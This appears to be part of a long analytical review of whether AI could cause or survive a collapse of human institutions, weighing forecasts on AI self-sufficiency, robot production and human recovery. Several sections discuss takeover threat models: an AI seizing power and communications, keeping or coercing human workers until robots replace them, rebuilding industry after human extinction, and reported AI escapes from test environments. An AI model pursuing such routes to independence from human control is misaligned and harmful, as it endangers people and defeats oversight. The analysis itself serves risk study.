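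These cases suggest that a collapse would take decades, leave many survivors and spare some neighbouring societies. Tainter defines a collapse as taking no more than a few decades, which is fast by historical standards but much slower than a blackout. He also argues that a state with strong rivals doesn't collapse on its own, because a neighbour takes it over, so modern states would have to collapse together. Kemp thinks the next collapse could be the worst yet because the whole world is now interconnected.

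The comparison between the fall of the Roman Empire and a collapse involving AI fails in at least two ways. Most people in the empire were farmers and could go on farming without it, whereas somebody on the twentieth floor of an apartment block can't get water without electricity. A modern breakdown could also kill people much faster.

The other difference is that unequal societies often fell because their rulers needed farmers and soldiers, who could run away or refuse to fight. If AI removed that need, a very unequal society might last indefinitely, and history would be misleading in the opposite direction.

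### Jedlička's missing feedback

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh and *Gradual Disempowerment* both treat society as passive. He says their scenarios include positive feedback, in which one harm makes the next one worse, but leave out negative feedback, in which a harm provokes people to reduce it. He calls this a form of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow.

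A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let *D* be the damage to institutions on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is a general collapse. Each year AI adds *h* points of new harm, existing damage grows by a fraction *r* because harms reinforce each other, and people repair a fraction *s* of it:

next year's D = D × (1 + r − s) + h

Suppose *h* is 2 and *r* is 10%. (Again, the numbers are invented.)

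| Share of damage people repair each year (s) | Result |
|---|---|
| 0% | Collapse in 19 years |
| 10% | Collapse in 50 years |
| 20% | Damage never rises above 20 |

The same harms lead to ruin or to a lasting but tolerable mess, depending on how people respond.

Jedlička slightly overstates his case. Kasirzadeh does mention citizens who resist surveillance, though she says governments respond by watching them more closely. Her diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries, and she says that society's capacity to correct itself declines as harms pile up. She therefore expects *s* to shrink as damage grows, rather than assuming it is zero. Jedlička expects damage to make people angrier and better organised, but neither of them has measured *s*.

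A review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI supports his broader complaint. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found that few of the papers considered politics, infrastructure or what people might do. The reviewers are openly sceptical of the field, and they searched for papers in September 2024, before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared.

Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could redirect AI's development. The first is interpretation. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, whether AI caused a round of layoffs may matter less than whether the public blames AI for it.

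Interpretation can then lead to mobilisation. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of this in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to poison training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. He notes that the workers at risk today are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. He also imagines people whose livelihoods depend on AI countermobilising as a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to fight the "anti-AI radicals".

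Institutions also differ from country to country. The European Union has stronger protection for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control over companies, so Jedlička doubts the whole world would slide in the same direction at the same speed. Early choices can also be hard to undo. Parliament settled a dispute over the width of British railway tracks with the Gauge Act of 1846, and Jedlička expects today's decisions about training data or releasing models openly to have similarly lasting effects.

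Finally, people may become attached to AI. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak, and sought comfort from them when their mothers were away. Children who grow up with such machines might later defend them. Other people may resist AI because they feel it restricts their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance.

Some of these mechanisms, such as attachment and early choices, could make a bad arrangement permanent just as easily as they could limit harm. Resistance has also had mixed results. The Luddites lost after the government sent some 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, although historians generally think the Swing rioters delayed the spread of threshing machines. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted security forces to hold off any revolt, but he doesn't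 show why they are wrong.

### When fear of AI causes the conflict

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social order that happens because people *expect* very advanced AI, whereas writers usually assume that the AI would arrive before society is transformed. The reaction has to be strong enough to change how AI develops, so protests and new regulations don't qualify by themselves.

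For example, if a leading company announced that its next model would do all office work within two years, unions might call a general strike, families might stop buying houses, one government might ban large training runs, and another might seize its country's biggest AI laboratory. All of this could happen even if the model turned out to be disappointing.

Jedlička thinks such a reaction might prevent the most advanced AI from being built, making the prediction self-defeating. The reaction might also fail, and a government that crushed a revolt could entrench the existing order for decades. He doesn't make a forecast, and accepts that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, apparently without warning.

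His idea makes public resistance look less reassuring. A general strike that stops work on data centres also stops work in hospitals. Panic about future job losses can cause a recession that puts people out of work now. In the model above, trying to repair one kind of damage would add to another. The likely result would be a general collapse in which AI development stopped too, although AI might keep advancing in a country that avoided the unrest.

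The concept's main weakness is that it has no threshold. Almost any large conflict involving AI could count as a social singularity afterwards, and Jedlička gives no measure that would identify one in advance.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject technological determinism, but they expect a much calmer outcome. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything without escaping human control. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. The last stage is slow. For example, factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them.

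If AI follows this pattern, institutions have time to adapt. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that the transformative effects will take decades to unfold. He says that society still has work to do on catastrophic risks but is "on track", and he advises governments to improve resilience and encourage adoption. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that standards and regulators made aviation, medicine and nuclear energy safer, but they say this shows only that adaptation is possible, since institutions can improve and still fall behind.

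The rapid progress of AI models does not refute the essay. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* criticizes the many readers who came round to its view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, arguing that one product should not change anyone's mind about AI's long-term path. The same reasoning applies to an impressive model. What happens in workplaces is a better test, and the evidence there fits the essay fairly well. AI's abilities have grown quickly, yet US productivity is still growing at roughly its recent average rate.

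But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". He isn't very worried about AI that improves itself. The exception is a large one, though, because many of his opponents expect exactly this kind of sudden jump in AI's abilities. AI has already sped up research at Anthropic, which doesn't prove that such a jump is coming but makes the exception harder to ignore.

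Adoption is also uneven, which is a more immediate problem for the argument. A court may take ten years to approve an AI tool, while the people who sue in that court can start using a chatbot today. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to doubt that AI will replace most workers in the next few years, but those reasons are much less reassuring about institutions that have to accept whatever the public sends them.

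### Lawsuits, protests and public opinion

Some people are already trying to stop AI companies. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They argue under California's unfair competition law that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. They also say AI has harmed them directly by forcing them to divert resources from other work.

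Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the complaint describes recent incidents in which AI systems escaped from test environments and attacked government websites. The complaint also quotes the companies' leaders on the possibility that AI could destroy civilisation. Jedlička would expect this kind of evidence, because a prediction about future AI has become a reason to act against it now.

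State governments have taken similar steps. In September Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It didn't say the lawsuit was the reason, and the pause has since ended. Eight other states sued in October. Among other things, they want a court to bar the company from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

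None of this amounts to a social singularity yet, because no court has granted such an order. Even a complete victory in San Francisco would not bind a laboratory in China. But the plaintiffs are relying on the courts, and they will need judges with enough time to hear the case. If AI-assisted lawsuits overloaded the California courts, they would also weaken one of the public's main ways of resisting AI.

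Opponents of AI companies have different goals. Three days before the nonprofits sued, police arrested five people who had blocked an employee entrance at Anthropic's Manhattan offices. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* explains that these protesters opposed the company's plan to sell shares to the public because they feared that an AI bubble could crash the economy. Anthropic went ahead with the sale.

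The public appears to favour more caution, although the most direct survey on collapse dates from October 2023, long before the current models existed. Researchers asked AI experts and registered US voters how likely and how serious they considered 18 risks from AI, ranging from misinformation to the collapse of civilisation. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports that voters rated the risks as both more likely and more serious than the experts did, and wanted slower development. Both groups preferred international oversight to leaving the matter to national governments or companies. The comparison between voters and experts covers the risks as a set, so it doesn't show that most voters expected a collapse.

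A later paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three experiments with 10,800 participants, who were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe increased their concern about catastrophe without reducing their other worries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which uses survey data from five countries, argues that campaigns about jobs, relationships and mental health could create political demand for regulating AI. CFG's summary of it, *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, says that warnings about extinction have not led to sustained action, and that tests on 1,063 people support a focus on nearer harms. The organisations behind these two publications want the public to mobilise, but their findings agree with those of the larger experiments.

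That is moderately good news about accumulative risk, because most of the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario are everyday ones. People don't have to believe in a coming collapse to object to losing their jobs to software or being monitored by it. But they will probably fight each harm separately. For example, the Hollywood writers won a contract that limits the use of AI in scripts, but it doesn't protect a power grid.

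## Could advanced AI keep running if human society failed?

AI could keep advancing through a lasting general breakdown only if it could supply itself. Palladium's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* says that all software still relies on people, so if their culture collapsed, the software would too. The essay adds that a sufficiently general AI might escape this dependence by staffing and defending its own robotic industry.

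### What AI needs, from milliseconds to years

Electricity is the most urgent need. In July 2024, six faults in 82 seconds disturbed the grid in an area with many data centres. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, according to the American Public Power Association, but the data centres' protective equipment disconnected about 1,500 megawatts of demand, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that after several faults in a row, many backup systems couldn't return to the grid automatically. Staff had to reconnect them by hand, and the demand didn't return for hours.

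*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes a larger case, in which a fault on a single Virginia power line caused about 3,800 megawatts of demand to switch to backup power. That was a record for PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. PJM says voltage and frequency swung widely but the grid had no serious reliability problems. Backup power presumably kept most of the computers running both times. But diesel generators need fuel deliveries, and a neglected grid might have faults like these every day.

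Cooling can't stop for long either. Uptime Institute (2023) found that data centres could tolerate a cooling failure for minutes, but most of those sites used air cooling. Dense AI servers often use liquid, and Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) warns that they can reach critical temperatures within seconds. A spare pump normally takes over, but somebody then has to replace the broken one. Replacement parts come from factories, which have staffing problems of their own. Saville (2026), who has a business interest in machining, argues that AI data centres ultimately depend on computer-controlled machine tools and that skilled operators for these tools are becoming scarce.

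The chips last much longer. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI, lasts about five to seven years. If a hypothetical 10% of the remaining chips failed each year, about half would still work after six and a half years and about a tenth after 22.

Making new chips involves far more work than keeping old ones running. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra lists some of the steps: extracting very pure quartz from specialised mines, making it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and building data centres to hold the chips and new power sources to run them.

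The table puts these needs in order. The figures for repairs, parts and materials are rough guesses.

| What AI needs | How long it can run without it | Who supplies it now |
|---|---|---|
| Steady electricity | Milliseconds, then minutes on batteries and perhaps days on generators | Grid operators, line crews, fuel drivers |
| Cooling | Seconds to minutes | Technicians, water companies |
| Repairs | Days to weeks | Technicians on site |
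| Spare parts | Weeks to months | Machinists, warehouse staff, freight workers |
| New chips | Several years | Chip engineers and the makers of their machines |
| Newly mined materials | Years, while stocks and scrap last | Miners, chemists, shipping crews |

An AI that stops running may be recoverable, because its model is a file that could sit on a disk for years. A three-month blackout would halt it, but people could restart it afterwards if they still had the hardware and knew how to use it. A breakdown would end AI permanently only if it outlasted the spare parts and the skills needed to run it.

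### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra defined self-sufficient AI in January 2026 as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could make more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. These systems would first have to repair and eventually replace everything they ran on. They could add copies for a while by making their software more efficient, but later they would need more hardware. To keep growing, they would have to find new materials when the old ones ran short, cope with their own pollution, and protect themselves from threats such as geomagnetic storms. She says AI clearly couldn't do this when she wrote.

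Whether AI could keep running without people depends on how it has been deployed as well as what it can do. An AI might know how to rebuild a power station and still fail because people had kept that job for themselves and there were no robots at the site. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would make automation within the AI industry lag behind AI's capabilities by more than a couple of years, since the industry is keen on new technology and could buy suppliers that were slow to automate.

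Rapid automation is believable for AI laboratories and chip designers, but less so for electric utilities and copper mines, which have regulators, unions and equipment that their owners expect to use for decades. A software company could buy a mine, but it would still have to automate it.

Cotra later divided the path into three milestones in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, each defined by what would happen to an industry if its human workers were removed. Today, almost every industry would stop. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines could produce at least some output on their own, "parity" when losing the AI would do more harm than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise without the people, as it would in chess.

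Cotra applies these milestones separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers the chips, factories and power plants. She expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and wouldn't be shocked if it had already happened. An AI company could have machines doing all its research while still relying on human electricians. The production milestones matter much more for whether AI could survive a breakdown.

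Even if factories could still make enough chips to keep AI running, AI might shrink a great deal. Suppose that 10% of chips fail each year and that factories normally make new chips equal to 40% of the existing stock. If losing the human workers cut production by 95%, the factories would replace only 2% of the original stock each year. The number of working chips would fall to a fifth of the original number, at which point production would match failures. AI would survive at that size if those chips could still run the factories.

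### Five years or fifty

Informed people disagree widely about when AI could become self-sufficient. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra says self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%.

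They disagree less about how clever AI will become. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he expects the physical side to take much longer. His favourite example is Starship, a company whose robots delivered lunches around a university campus. They seemed to work so well six years earlier that Lee expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but they still aren't, and he suspects that repairs, the need for human help and thin profits slowed their spread.

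Cotra also considers a route that doesn't need humanoid robots. A superintelligent AI in a data centre might direct people and machines in laboratory research until they produced tiny, partly biological machines that copied themselves. She doesn't think anyone can give this a very low probability. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find a way, but he thinks it might need a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop. Nothing like these self-copying machines exists yet, so there is much more evidence for the argument about robots.

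### Robot hands and how long they last

Lee doubts that any robot matches the human hand, which has many touch sensors, moves precisely and heals when cut. He is just as concerned about durability, because a human body can work for decades while a robot may need repairs within days. Cotra suspects that control software limits robots more than their bodies do, and she thinks the same was true of self-driving cars.

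Evidence from late 2026 partly supports both of them. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity. It also describes how OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed for physical work, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. Both facts support Cotra's view. But robot hands are still far less sensitive than human hands, which can easily find a single grain of sand by touch.

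Durability is a bigger problem, as Lee expected. *人形机器人的寿命短板* (彭, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes a robot company that bought robotic hands from a supplier and found they broke after lifting five-kilogram loads about 50 times. The hands' manufacturer calls this an isolated case and says its products have survived up to a million cycles in tests under load. But an engineer at the warehouse-robot company Geek+ says leading hands last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, and a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 a day. At that rate, a hand lasts about one to two months. Tesla is also struggling to make its Optimus robot's hands durable and to assemble them reliably, according to *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026).

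A company with human technicians can treat a worn-out robot hand as an expense, but the time robots spend on repairs determines whether self-sufficient AI can survive. If a robot works for 30 days before its hands fail, and other robots need three days of work to make and fit new ones, a tenth of all robot labour goes into replacing hands. If the hands fail after two days, the robots can't keep themselves working, let alone run a mine.

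Lee concedes that robots' clumsy hands might not matter much if the robots were cheap and reliable, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. Many factories already take this approach with simple grippers.

### How quickly robots could multiply

Cotra asks whether forecasters should extrapolate robot production, as they do for solar panels or batteries, once everyone agrees that a robot is good enough. Lee accepts that growth becomes fairly predictable after that point, but he finds it hard to predict when that point will come. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, but few people could have said then how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

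The number of robots is growing fast. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They warn that this pace is probably not typical, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity.

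Counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 vary widely. A Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). A research firm counted about 19,100 worldwide and expects roughly 60,000 for the full year (An ninh Thủ đô, *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*).

Suppose self-sufficient AI needed ten million humanoids and none of them ever wore out. If annual output started at 60,000 in 2026 and doubled every year, factories would have made that many by 2033. If it doubled every two years, they would have done so by 2038. Both dates are decades before Lee's median forecast of about 2076, so his forecast depends much more on what robots can do and how long they last than on how many of them factories can produce.

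According to Denain and Rivière, the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint, most limits production of humanoid robots. The current supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Their estimates leave out robots building robots, which could speed up production later.

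Their estimate also assumes that ordinary human engineers and factory workers are running the expansion, and a society that was breaking down couldn't count on them. Most of the robots would have to exist before the breakdown, so its timing matters. In 2026 there are tens of thousands of humanoid robots, most of which aren't doing productive work. An early breakdown would therefore leave AI with almost no robots to do physical work.

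### What robots can do in late 2026

Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that about five million industrial robots were operating in 2025, but most of them do fixed tasks on production lines that people set up, supply and repair.

Humanoid robots are supposed to do the remaining work, but so far they are slow. At a Chinese factory that makes wheel bearings, they load parts successfully more than 98% of the time, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. Each part takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. The robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. Humanoids probably won't take on skilled car-factory jobs, such as wiring and welding, for at least eight years, according to the same article.

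A humanoid at BMW's plant in South Carolina loaded 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* points out that the robot did only this task, in a carefully prepared space, and that humanoids slow down or stop when a part or its position changes. A robot repairing a damaged power station would face many such changes.

Robots are getting better at handling unfamiliar situations. Market Business News reports that robots from the company Figure completed 56% of household chores in 30 homes they had never been in, compared with 9% without training on the company's recordings of human behaviour. But a repair robot that failed almost half the time would soon fall behind on repairs.

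Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Samsung plans to make its factories worldwide fully or almost fully automatic by 2030, with humanoids on the assembly lines and AI agents supervising them. Samsung is one of the largest makers of memory chips, so the plan is relevant to Cotra's argument. But the difference between "fully" and "almost fully" is what she and Lee disagree about. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with cheap specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, because using a humanoid to finish the job would cost more than it saved. That would greatly increase productivity but leave AI dependent on people.

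### Unwritten skill and distant suppliers

Chip factories also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know things like which setting stops a particular machine from failing.

Cotra replies that AI companies badly need more chips, so they have good reason to train AI on what chip factory workers do. She adds that future AI may be able to learn the job by reading the manuals, doing it badly at first and improving through trial and error. Lee agrees that building more factories would be profitable, but he suspects that most of their routine work is already automated and that the remaining human expertise is the hardest part to copy.

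The argument changes in a real breakdown, because the engineers would still be alive. They might stop coming to work if their pay became worthless, or leave the city if it ran out of food. AI would then need to have learned their skills already, or be able to find and pay them. Recording more of their knowledge now would make AI less dependent on them, but it would also help people rebuild.

Chips also depend on many ordinary components. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, asked how anyone could separate the industries that support AI from the rest of the economy when automating the production of thousands of such components would bring little profit. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to produce them, much as broad training taught language models coding, essay writing and history at about the same time.

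Lee imagines a mine in Chile that machines run almost entirely. If they can't do the last 1% of the work, somebody has to be there to do it. The same is true of work on telephone poles, in forests and in crawl spaces all over the world, so the people AI still depends on couldn't all live in one town.

Political decisions can cut off such a supply chain even while society is still functioning. An ninh Thủ đô reports that in late July the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids, four-legged robots and their components on security grounds. Supplies could still come from elsewhere, but if China really makes nearly all the world's humanoids, a country cut off from it would start with very few.

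### How few people could keep AI running?

An easier milestone is AI that still needs some people for physical work. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI makes the decisions and people wearing head cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. These people wouldn't need to understand chip-making, since the AI would tell them what to pick up. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything.

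Cotra thinks thousands of people, working alongside millions of robots, could plausibly be enough to keep advanced AI running. Lee at first says tens of millions, then says he doesn't know whether it would take millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people.

If 30 million people do this work now, automating 99% of it would leave 300,000 people, and getting down to 3,000 would require automating 99.99%. Both figures assume the remaining work can be combined into full-time jobs. A technician who is needed for 15 minutes a day at a remote mine still has to live nearby, so the last 1% of the work could require far more than 1% of the people.

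The number of people an AI needs also matters politically. If it needed only a few thousand, it might find enough volunteers or force people to help. AI Impacts thinks it would be much harder to win over or enslave everyone with the relevant skills, because they live all over the world. Cotra believes AI might still take control while it relied on people for important physical work. She wants researchers to map the whole system, measure how many people could disappear without affecting AI, and track how fast that number changes.

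### What would keep the workers working?

Those workers would need food, homes, medicine, safe roads and childcare, and so would the people who provided them. If one person in 20 did this work, 300,000 workers would require a society of six million, about the size of Denmark. Ten million workers would require a society of 200 million. Neither society could support itself without farms, hospitals and some way of settling disputes.

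A state or company might be able to protect an enclave where these institutions still worked. The enclave would resemble Hammond's self-governing city of AI engineers, but it would also need plumbers and farmers, and it would have to keep trading with distant mines. Its residents might have decent lives while people outside had no police or electricity.

Forced labour is another possibility. Robots and cameras might make it easier to guard people, but they would also need repairs, and a mistreated technician could do a great deal of damage with simple tools. Forced labour might work for simple jobs like carrying boxes, but it would work less well for jobs that depend on judgement or on reporting faults honestly.

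Trade would probably be the most stable arrangement. An AI could offer medicine, electricity or protection to people who maintained its machines. As long as it needed them, they could demand better terms by refusing to work. This resembles the argument about gradual disempowerment, in which citizens have some influence because institutions need them. But only the people the AI needed would have this influence, and it would shrink as robots learned to do more of their jobs.

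None of these arrangements combines advanced AI with a complete breakdown. Each one keeps some institutions working, for the people who keep AI working.

### Could a few robots rebuild industry?

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks AI could survive from a very small start. He imagines that everyone has died, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a chip connected to a solar panel, with two remote-controlled robots. The robots build more robots from scrap and collect chips and solar panels from houses and data centres. Each working chip runs another copy of the AI. Solar panels can last 25 to 30 years or more, and Byrnes thinks carefully kept chips could last for decades, so the AIs could have decades to learn to make new ones.

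AI could make chips with simpler methods than today's industry, which people designed to keep costs down. Byrnes suggests drawing circuits with beams of electrons instead of using the most advanced lithography machines. Nobody would choose this method for mass production because it is much slower, but electron-beam machines should be far easier to build. AI could make up for their slowness by filling enormous warehouses with them.

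One critic replied that the grid would break down within days and power stations within weeks or months, so the AI would run out of electricity long before it could build anything. Byrnes answered that he had chosen solar panels for that reason, and that a good engineer could connect one directly to a chip using car batteries and ordinary parts. The critic then accepted that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

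Another doubter thought the robots would die out because each one built from scrap would be a little clumsier and less reliable than the one that made it. The outcome depends on whether an average robot can build more than one good replacement before it breaks. If each builds 1.5, the population grows, but if each builds 0.9, two original robots lead to only about 20 in total. With hands that last a month or two, today's robots might not manage even 0.9.

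Byrnes also assumes that a human-level mind will run on about one chip. If controlling each robot took thousands of GPUs, the group could run out of usable chips before it learned to make more. He doubts that robots will need so much computing power, and acknowledges that his argument depends on this. The best AI models of 2026 run in large data centres, so his scenario requires AI to become much more efficient as well as more capable.

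In a breakdown, survivors would also compete with the robots for materials. The roof panels, batteries and car parts that Byrnes's robots collect freely would be among the most valuable things people had left. A family might damage or destroy a robot that tried to take its solar panels.

### The risk of untested skills

AI Impacts argues that an AI with long-term goals should hesitate to kill everyone, even if it could. It couldn't be sure it knew how to run power stations and make chips until it had tried, and failure would end its plans. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than an AI lying.

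A reader of the essay complained that it doesn't look at the problem from the AI's side and so overlooks ways to reduce the risk. On the forum version, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" means transformative AI), one commenter thinks a greedy AI's easiest path would be to keep some people around, perhaps for generations, until it no longer needed them.

Another describes a "nuclear meltdown" case that fits institutional breakdown better than a planned attack does. A fairly weak AI seizes computers, communications and power without accounting for the consequences, and society collapses. Later the AI needs maintenance and tries to call the people who could do it, but the phones don't work and nobody is there to answer.

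The argument from AI Impacts doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to an AI that plans for its own survival. Overloaded courts, failed banks and damaged power grids could also bring down a society while its AI systems were still following instructions and had never tried to run a mine. Their skills would be untested because nobody had expected to need them, and the breakdown could come before they were ready.

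### Why an unresponsive society could still supply AI

AI could keep running even if institutions stopped responding to people, because a government that ignored its citizens, or automated firms that traded mainly with each other, could still supply what AI needs. AI could therefore advance for decades without being self-sufficient.

A partial breakdown could also spare the supplies that AI depends on. Schools, pension offices and civil courts could fail without immediately stopping a data centre, although AI would eventually need the engineers those schools would have trained. A breakdown in one country might have little effect on AI elsewhere, unless that country was Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of the most advanced chips. The part of society that would have to keep working for AI to run would be large if Lee is right about how many people AI needs, but could become quite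 small within ten years if Cotra is right.

Whether advanced AI keeps running may depend on who gets electricity when there isn't enough. In an ordinary emergency, a grid operator might cut off data centres to keep hospitals and homes warm, but a government that depended on AI for its money, army and administration might cut off homes to keep the data centres running.

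## Could people recover, and how bad would the outcome be?

People who lost electricity at home so that data centres could keep running might one day get it back. To recover, enough people would have to survive, with land, water and energy not taken up by machines. Some would have to know how to grow food, mend a pump or treat an infection without help from AI. They would also need some power to change the rules, which comfortable people could easily overlook. If institutions had broken down, food and skills would probably run short first, whereas if institutions still worked but no longer responded to people, people might have plenty of both but no influence over the courts and ministries that governed them.

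### A long collapse and a permanent one

Sienicki and Sienicki treat how long a collapse lasts and whether people could recover from it as separate questions. If a society went without a power grid for 200 years but could still build one, its collapse would be long but not irreversible. Recovery wouldn't have to bring back today's governments or technology, only enough capacity for a viable civilisation.

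It is hard to prove that a collapse is permanent, because people who haven't recovered by a certain date might still recover later. Anyone who calls a collapse permanent has to explain what would stop every later generation from rebuilding.

Suppose, using invented figures, that survivors have a 5% chance of recovering in each 25-year generation. They then have a 64% chance of recovering within 500 years and an 87% chance within 1,000. But if the chance starts at 5% and halves with each generation, as it might while skilled people die and their books rot, their chance of ever recovering is only about 10%.

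By this test, a general breakdown seems unlikely to be permanent if enough people survive it, because nobody would be in charge to stop them from rebuilding. Loss of responsiveness is more worrying. A government with automated police could block reform for as long as its machines worked, and its citizens' chances of changing it might get worse every year.

People could also recover in one way but not in another, for example by rebuilding their farms and power stations without regaining a say over the AI systems that governed them. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn against multiplying the chances of avoiding different outcomes as if they were independent. If the chance of avoiding each of extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment is 90%, the chance of avoiding all three could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

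### Why AI failures might keep people independent

People tend to lose skills they never use, so they might stay more independent if AI failed from time to time. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) explores this with a model of natural selection.

In each generation, people either keep the ability to live without AI or rely on it. In normal times, independence reduces the number of children they raise by a fraction *c*. With probability *p*, AI fails during a generation, and then only independent people have any children. People inherit a tendency *f*, which is the probability that they choose independence. The long-run growth rate of a group with tendency *f* is

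p log[f(1 − c)] + (1 − p) log(1 − cf)

This is highest when

f = p / c

or when f = 1, if *p* is larger than *c*.

A group that always relied on AI would grow fastest at first but die out at the first failure, while one that was always independent would survive every failure but might grow too slowly in between. Selection therefore favours a mixture. If independence reduces growth by 30% and AI fails in 15% of generations, half the people stay independent. If AI fails in only 3%, a tenth do.

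Lo and Zhao then assume that people's power to penalise harmful AI systems, for example by denying them computing power, is proportional to the share of people who are independent. AI systems that help people also pay a cost, because they use resources that they could have spent on copying themselves. Helpful systems outgrow selfish ones only if

(p / c) × largest possible penalty > cost of helping

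where p / c counts as 1 if it is any higher. In Lo and Zhao's example, independence costs 30%, helping costs 20%, and the largest possible penalty is 50%. More than 40% of people must then be independent, which requires AI to fail in more than 12% of human generations.

Lo and Zhao estimate that each human generation now spans 25 to 120 AI generations, or cycles of training and deployment. If there are 50 cycles and AI has a 1% chance of failing in each, it has about a 40% chance of failing within a human generation, and selection favours full independence. If AI becomes five times as reliable, that chance falls below 10% and the independent share falls to 32%. The penalty is then only 16%, too weak to make helping worthwhile. People have then lost control of AI because it improved, without anyone deciding to give up control.

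These assumptions are severe: people in the model don't plan ahead, failures affect everyone at once, and evaluators never mistake a harmful system for a helpful one. The result also depends on how bad a failure is. If dependent people still raised a tenth of the usual number of children during a failure, the same method would cut the independent share from 32% to 17%. Selection among humans would also take far too long to keep up with AI. The reasoning is more convincing for habits and businesses, which can change within years. For example, a hospital that pays nurses to practise with paper records looks wasteful while its computers work, but it is better prepared if they fail.

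In the rest of Lo and Zhao's model, people choose which AI systems to restart after a failure. If AI depends completely on people for restarts, the human population can't shrink to nothing, because a smaller population restarts fewer systems, so AI does less harm and people get a chance to recover. If AI can repair itself and outgrow the human population, a human decline may accelerate.

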